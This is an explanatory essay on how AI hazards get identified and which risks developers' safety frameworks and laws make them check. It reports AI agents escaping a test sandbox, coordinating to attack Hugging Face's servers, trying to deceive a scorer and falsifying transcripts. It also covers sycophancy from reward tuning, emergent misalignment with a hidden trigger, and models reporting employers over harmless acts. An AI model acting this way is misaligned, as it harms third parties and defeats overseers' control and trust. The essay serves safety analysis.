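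The fault could even have improved the update's results in the user trial, because people may approve of an answer that flatters them. OpenAI thinks something similar happened in training, where a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For example, an honest answer might score 8 on the original reward and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the original reward counts for 70 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.9. If the two rewards count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 7.

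OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem in combination. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing tests with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and argues that the company released the update too early. The account comes from OpenAI alone, but a company has little reason to falsely admit that it overruled its own testers.

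OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the other measurements look good. The new tests should catch more flattery. Letting concerns block a release could also catch a fault nobody has named yet, although it will sometimes delay a harmless update over a tester's vague worry.

### A result that surprised researchers: emergent misalignment

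In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code containing a security flaw, with no warning about the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

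The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The lower rate is probably the better guide to how often the behaviour appears, since the eight questions were partly chosen to show it. An AI model graded the answers, so the exact rates also depend on the grader. In a later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported rates of up to 50 percent for a newer model.

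The effect disappeared when they trained models on otherwise similar data with secure code. It also largely disappeared when the code was equally insecure but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind it matters.

In another experiment, a model's training data contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Without the marker, fewer than one answer in 1,000 was misaligned. A tester who didn't know about the marker would almost certainly have approved the model.

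The team surveyed researchers before publishing to find out whether the result was predictable. They mixed the real findings with other plausible results and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real ones highly surprising. Asking beforehand avoids hindsight bias, but someone outside the survey may still have predicted the effect.

Researchers already knew of a related hazard. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that further training, even on harmless data, can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Betley's models, by contrast, still refused most such requests but offered harmful ideas when nobody had asked for any, so a developer who checked only for refusals could have missed the problem. Of the cases here, emergent misalignment is the clearest example of an unlisted hazard, though it arose in an experiment and harmed nobody.

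Once researchers had named the behaviour, they could test for it. By June 2025, OpenAI researchers had found a pattern of activity inside a model that accompanied the misaligned answers, and had reversed the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

### A test that became an attack: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents, which can execute commands and use tools, on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

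OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26, describe what happened. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote the second report with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Several assumptions about the test environment turned out to be false:

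- **The agents could not communicate with each other.** METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.
- **They had no internet access.** OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get past them.
- **The tasks had solutions.** Some were impossible, which the people who designed them had not intended. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.
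- **The records were accurate.** Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total, and each was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one of the other 700. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up and instead turned to riskier strategies as they kept trying. It now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping.

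According to METR, many of the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned a passing score, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' results.

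The two reports differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly interested in the scorer. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They didn't examine OpenAI's response or verify its report. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note.

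OpenAI had named several of these hazards in advance. It had restricted internet access because agents might misuse it, and researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score highly. Cooperation between agents working on separate tasks looks closer to an unlisted hazard. OpenAI says it did not discover rare cases of this from training until it was investigating the incident.

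In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. They repaired the affected system, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. By July, somebody in the company knew even about the cooperation between agents.

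OpenAI also uses AI monitors to read the reasoning that models write while they work. These might have helped, but the company did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this attack, and a monitor will do better on an incident its designers have already examined.

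### Whether the hazards are usually known

In three of these cases, someone at the company knew about the hazard, or an important part of it, before the harm occurred. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is the usual pattern. They reviewed studies of disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of Challenger, and concluded that people had known of the dangers but that, for social, political and economic reasons, organisations had not acted on them. They want AI companies to give senior staff responsibility for safety and to reward employees who raise objections.

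An organisation can try to deal with a known hazard and still fail because it states the required property wrongly. An American healthcare program chose which patients should get extra help. Its developers were concerned about racial bias, but they used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

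Kroll and colleagues are probably right that organisations ignore many warnings, but they studied disasters with hindsight, so they can't show what share of all failures this accounts for. Knowledge of a hazard can also range from an operator's encounter with a jaywalker to an engineer's general belief that AI systems sometimes cheat. Nobody can count the hazards that have not yet caused a recognised failure. A company therefore needs ways to act on known hazards and to search for others.

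### Red teams and automated auditors

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave before somebody else does. It often begins with a list of forbidden behaviour. In a 2025 competition described by Andy Zou and colleagues, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break the rules of 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts (about 3 percent) succeeded. Participants could invent new methods, but the organisers had decided what counted as a violation. Such a competition finds many new ways to cause the listed hazards but few hazards that the organisers left out.

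Open-ended red-teaming also doesn't specify in advance which failure to look for. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which did not find it, could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its training data and internal workings.

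The teams knew there was something to find. A team investigating an ordinary new model doesn't know whether there is, and may stop too early or treat a strange answer as a harmless quirk.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. In results published in July 2025, a single agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of its attempts. When another system combined the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42 percent. A different agent, designed to search widely, found seven out of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in other models.

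Running more agents helps only if someone can tell which of them is right. If ten agents work independently and each has a 13 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 percent. But the other agents will also return findings, many of them wrong.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one AI model plays a user and invents situations, and another grades the conversations. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. In some of the invented workplaces, models reported their employer for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed test of whether models report fraud would probably not have included that situation.

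Petri still depends on two lists that people wrote, the 111 instructions for the auditor and the 36 qualities on which the grader scores each conversation. Both lists are broad, and the auditor can depart far from its instructions, so the tool can find things its designers never imagined. But a behaviour that affects none of the 36 scores will probably go unnoticed unless a person reads the conversation.

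The transcripts in the METR investigation were so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents", and they spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They could hardly have covered so much material in the time they had without AI, but using it made some of their counts less certain. Their automated classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with the records.

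### Using AI to draw up the hazard list

AI can also help earlier, when a team draws up its hazard list. In 2023, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber had an analyst ask ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, and judged that such a model could help human analysts. The same year, Yi Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT for STPA, Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands, on an automatic braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable without human supervision, but thought that a carefully designed combination of the two might do better than experts.

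A language model's main advantage is the amount of text it was trained on. Most of the reactive incidents that the Chemical Safety Board reviewed involved hazards already in the literature. A small chemical company with no specialist could ask a model what happens when acid enters a bleach tank and get the right answer in seconds. The model's task is harder if the company doesn't think to mention the acid, but it might still identify the hazard by working through HAZOP's guide words for every tank.

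A model might also raise hundreds of other possibilities. Suppose it suggests 400 hazards for the waterworks, and only 10 are both new to the team and worth its attention. The team has to read an average of 40 suggestions to find each useful one, and if its members get bored, as HAZOP teams do, they may reject some of the ten. A second model would not be a good test of completeness, because two models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same hazards.

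Researchers have also begun to apply the engineering methods to AI itself. In 2025, Simon Mylius used STPA on a published plan for controlling an AI agent that might work against its developer. He found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested that language models could do more of the analysis because its steps are systematic. He worked through only one example, and had no second team's analysis or accident record to compare it with. The evidence that AI makes hazard lists more complete is still much weaker than the evidence that it can add plausible entries to them.

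### Reports after release

Some failures are too rare to appear in any reasonable number of tests. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000, a developer who tests 10,000 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If 500 million people each have one conversation with the model in a week, about 5,000 of them will encounter it. User reports can reveal hazards that no test was likely to find, but only after some people have been exposed to them.

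With GPT-4o, OpenAI monitored users' feedback and its own data, and could see within two days of the full release that the model was misbehaving. The company acknowledges that actual use will sometimes reveal problems its tests missed. The model's flattery was relatively easy to notice because so many people saw it at once. A model that encouraged a few lonely users to depend on it might get no complaints and many good ratings.

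Public records also miss many AI failures. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before, using a database that relies heavily on news reports. The increase could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. A failure rate can't be calculated from the count, for the same reasons as with verified software.

Official reporting rules need definitions, so they too can miss failures that nobody thought to list. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of critical safety incident, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. GPT-4o's flattery would probably fit none of them. A broader rule would capture more unexpected failures, but also many trivial ones.

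After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Crash investigators work in a similar way, and the NTSB's report on Uber shows why such investigations are worth the time. A brief notice that a distracted operator had failed to brake would have been accurate but would have left out the discarded positions, the delayed braking and the missing second operator.

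### Recognising a problem

All these methods depend on some person or model recognising an unexpected behaviour as a problem. If a search produces the behaviour with probability s, and whoever examines the results recognises it with probability r, the chance of discovering the problem is

s × r

Suppose a search has a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty behaviour, and a reviewer who sees it has a 20 percent chance of recognising it as wrong. The chance of discovery is then 19 percent, and even a perfect search would raise it only to 20 percent. Seeing the behaviour repeatedly helps a reviewer who overlooked it by accident, but not one who has no reason to regard it as wrong and will dismiss it every time.

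While examining Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found a behaviour that was not clearly a hazard. When two copies of the model talked freely to each other, they tended to drift towards gratitude, spirituality and the nature of consciousness. In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, some of them harmful, it reached a similar state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations. Anthropic had not intentionally trained it to do this. Readers might see the behaviour as a harmless curiosity, a failure to stay on task, or a danger to users who already have unusual beliefs. After the behaviour was found, people still had to decide whether it belonged on a list of hazards.

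An AI judge can read far more conversations than a person can, and it can recognise some problems that nobody described to it. But it learned what counts as a problem from human writing and its developer's training, and it may share the faults of the model it is judging. For example, a judge that had learned to rate flattery highly would have given the GPT-4o update good marks.

Word of a problem also has to reach someone with the power to act. At OpenAI, expert testers noticed that GPT-4o had changed, and a team saw the first signs of the message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was clearly unethical and declined to take part. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The company has since linked its monitors to automatic alerts. For the most severe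 alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

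## Who decides what AI systems are checked for

The developers of the most powerful AI models largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for, and publish their choices in documents called safety frameworks. Each framework lists *tracked categories*, the kinds of severe risk the developer has committed to test for. It also sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

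### The developers' lists

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the company still applied it to a new model on September 1.

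| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked, with separate thresholds for known and new weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| Automation of AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
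| AI that undermines human control | Under research | Tracked | Tracked |
| Manipulation of people | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Tracked, but "exploratory" |

All three companies track biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. A gap elsewhere in the table means that the company's framework doesn't say in advance what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. The company may still test for the danger. Anthropic, for example, has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it has tested its models' hacking skills, and some of the models broke into real systems during the tests.

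OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it.

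These criteria focus attention on the worst sudden disasters, but they can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its severity. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because much of the relevant information is classified and the company can't fully study the subject without it. It also cited physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. OpenAI promises to keep researching these categories, and a promise to run a test that nobody can design would be of little use. But the criteria still leave some serious dangers without a required test.

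### Persuasion at OpenAI and manipulation at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o in August 2024, the model scored above "low" only in persuasion.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures that would apply instead: OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

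*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, though he noted that other companies do some of the same things.

OpenAI's decision is defensible if the framework is meant only for sudden catastrophes. But the measures that replaced the category don't include a pre-release test of whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. A ban on political campaigning restricts what customers may do with a model, and an investigation starts after somebody has misused it.

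Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision and appoints the group's members. The board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company added a category called "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this, including some with human participants.

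In the current version of its framework, Google DeepMind says it chose its risk areas based on early research, and warns that the manipulation threshold may change a great deal. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, much as OpenAI argued. Google DeepMind used these points to justify only moderate security against theft of the model, but it kept the manipulation category. The framework says that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but doesn't name them.

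The two companies considered similar dangers and partly agreed about them, but made opposite decisions. Neither framework contains a measurement that would show which decision was right. The disagreement seems to be about what belongs in a safety framework, and more testing would not settle that question.

In May 2026, OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists of risks. The list is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under EU and California law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk except manipulation, the framework describes three tiers of ability that a model might reach. OpenAI thinks that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

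That may be right for influence operations, which depend on fake accounts and receptive audiences as well as on the model. It also means adding manipulation to the list hasn't yet produced a threshold that could delay a release. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

### What the law lists

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the risks of powerful general-purpose models broadly. A "systemic risk" includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. The risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most capable models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act will require providers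 to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to consider foreseeable misuse.

A duty like this covers hazards that no legislator has listed, but somebody has to judge what is reasonably foreseeable. A developer has a reason to interpret the phrase narrowly, because every foreseeable risk means more work, while a regulator or court may interpret it too broadly in hindsight after an accident. Both sides would have better evidence if the developer kept a record of the hazards it considered and why it dismissed them.

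The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and received comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other organisations. Developers choose whether to sign it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

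- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They consider possible effects on each of the interests named in the Act, along with what they know about the model and similar models, and decide which effects are serious enough to count as systemic risks.

The four named risks still matter because a developer can't decide that they don't apply. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, also named large-scale discrimination. The final version doesn't include it among the four, so signatories have to assess it as a systemic risk only if their own search identifies it as one.

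California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a much narrower definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a powerful model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
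- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The large developers covered by the law have to publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks.

California's limits are far lower than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, compared with the law's 50, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, compared with the law's $1 billion. Anthropic says that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. Both companies therefore keep one list for the dangers they consider most serious and another to satisfy the law.

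The companies' and regulators' lists have partly the same origin. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The lists name many of the same dangers, but this overlap is therefore weak evidence that they are complete, as it was for the two defence contractors' matching hazard lists.

### Which lists would require a check for emotional dependence

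Suppose a chatbot is such pleasant company that some lonely users withdraw from their friends and families and come to depend on it. If it has 500 million users and one in a million of them suffers serious harm as a result over a year, such as a suicide attempt, then 500 people are seriously harmed that year.

SB 53 would probably not require a check for this. The number of people harmed is ten times its threshold, but the harm occurs in hundreds of separate incidents, and the chatbot has done none of the three things in the definition. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to remind users they know to be children at least every three hours to take a break. These rules require safeguards while people use the chatbot, but they don't require the developer to test beforehand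 whether a model makes people dependent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not require a check either, because five hundred people is below its threshold of thousands. If the rate of harm were ten times higher, 5,000 people would be enough, but the danger would still have to meet the framework's other criteria. It might not, because dependence usually develops slowly and people were already forming attachments to companion chatbots before 2021. Anthropic's policy concerns much larger disasters.

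Google DeepMind's category looks closer because it covers changes in people's beliefs and behaviour over many conversations. But the company classes manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm, so a chatbot that made people dependent without anyone intending it would not clearly qualify.

The EU Code's definition of harmful manipulation has a similar limit, since it refers to the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. The Code's open-ended duty to look for other risks is the only item on any of these lists that might require a check for dependence. Dependence on a large scale could affect public health, so a signatory that took the duty seriously would at least have to consider it. The signatory would have to test for it only if it judged the effect to be significant and specific to highly capable models.

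In October 2025, months after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI announced that it would add "emotional reliance" to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

A company may therefore test for a danger that isn't on any mandatory list. But it can drop a voluntary test more easily than one the law requires, and it doesn't have to say in advance what result would stop a release.

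### Developers and regulators as choosers

Developers usually know the most about their models. They see odd results during training, long before release, and have records of what millions of users do with the models. They can also change their lists quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, while the American list of reactive chemicals dates from 1992.

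Developers can remove a category as quickly as they add one, and they have a financial reason to keep the list short, because each category adds tests that could delay a profitable release. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI may have dropped persuasion for the reasons it gave rather than to make money, but outsiders can't easily tell, because the same people run the business and decide what to track.

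The decisions also depend on who does the work inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing severe risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's legal framework names the Head of Preparedness among the officials who can propose changes to it, so it matters whether that person has the staff to discover that a category is missing.

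Anthropic has a partial safeguard against the conflict of interest. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, but doesn't need its consent. The Trust also helps choose the board.

Regulators can require every developer to test for a danger, even unwilling ones. They can also impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 and up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic itself argues that third-party oversight of all the leading developers would probably be best. It says that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

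The main difficulty is keeping a legal list up to date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which determine whom the law covers. It doesn't require the same review for the definition of "catastrophic risk", even though that definition sets what developers have to look for. Changing it takes another act of the legislature.

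A broad duty such as the EU's doesn't go out of date in the same way, but it leaves much of the choice to the developer. Regulators then need enough technical knowledge to notice when a company's search for risks was careless, and much of their information comes from the company itself. The Code's two-part design is a reasonable compromise. Every signatory has to assess the four named risks, and the duty to search can cover dangers that the drafters didn't foresee. The design works only if regulators examine the searches as well as the test results.

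### What outside evaluators may add

Independent researchers have less to lose if a model's release is delayed, and they may notice dangers that employees have learned to ignore. Their main problem is access. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to test tracked categories if it decides a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Its advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. These arrangements let outsiders check OpenAI's results, but not decide what else it should look for. In its legal framework, the company says it "may" seek outside advice when it assesses risks.

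Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more freedom. They receive its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their own comments, including any disagreement with the company's main claims. They can publish anything except confidential information, so a reviewer could say that Anthropic has ignored an important danger, but the policy doesn't require the company to add that danger to its reports.

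Anthropic is still working towards regular reviews of this kind. They are compulsory only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The policy also bars organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic from carrying out the reviews.

In September 2026, companies promised outsiders a larger role. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

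An evaluator who works inside a company may see strange results early enough to suggest a new test. But access alone doesn't give the evaluator the power to add a category to the list of checks, and auditors usually check whether a company follows its existing rules. Outsiders could change the list only if the company or the law explicitly gave them that power.

The AI Act comes closer to doing this. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send a formal alert to the EU's AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The AI Office can then investigate and, if necessary, require the developer to act. The danger doesn't have to be on an existing list, but the experts have to find out about it, which is difficult if the evidence is inside the company.

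Evaluators also have interests of their own. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped choose and rank the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells testing and auditing to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations, including standards for red-teaming and protocols for audits, could expand the market for Irregular's services.

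The paper ranked standards for red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and formal verification of security properties ninth for importance. Another author co-founded a start-up that could benefit from wider use of formal verification. Gekker and colleagues handled the conflict of interest well by disclosing it and asking independent reviewers to look for bias. The recommendations may be sound, since people often sell testing because they think it is important. But a company that tests for cyberattacks has little commercial reason to argue that developers should spend the money on studying loneliness instead.

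### The people who would be harmed

People who may be harmed by a system have a claim to help decide what it is checked for, because they are the ones who suffer if a hazard is left out. They may also know about hazards that specialists miss. The delivery driver at the waterworks, for example, wouldn't need to know chemistry to ask why the list of losses left out harm to the people who fill the tanks.

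For other dangers, the public's lack of technical knowledge is a real obstacle. Few members of the public would suggest testing for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, or could say what score should cause concern. But the public could still help decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, and specialists could then turn those decisions into tests.

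A public panel's makeup also affects what it finds. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a random panel of 100 users has less than a 10 percent chance of including anyone it has harmed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If the organisers instead recruited from a group in which one person in ten had been harmed, perhaps through doctors or support groups, a panel of only 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). A random panel better represents public opinion about which risks are acceptable, but it is a poor way to discover a rare harm.

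The best-known trials of public input at AI companies have changed rules for how models behave rather than the list of dangers that developers test for. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

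Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two did about equally well on language and math tests, and the first showed less social bias. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its published rules for its models in response.

These trials show that members of the public can contribute principles that a company can use, and that using them need not make a model less capable. The trials are only indirect evidence about hazard lists, because participants answered questions about how a chatbot should behave. A company that wanted help with its hazard list would have to ask people how its chatbot had harmed them or might harm them. It would also have to commit in advance to testing some of their suggestions, or to explaining publicly why it had not.
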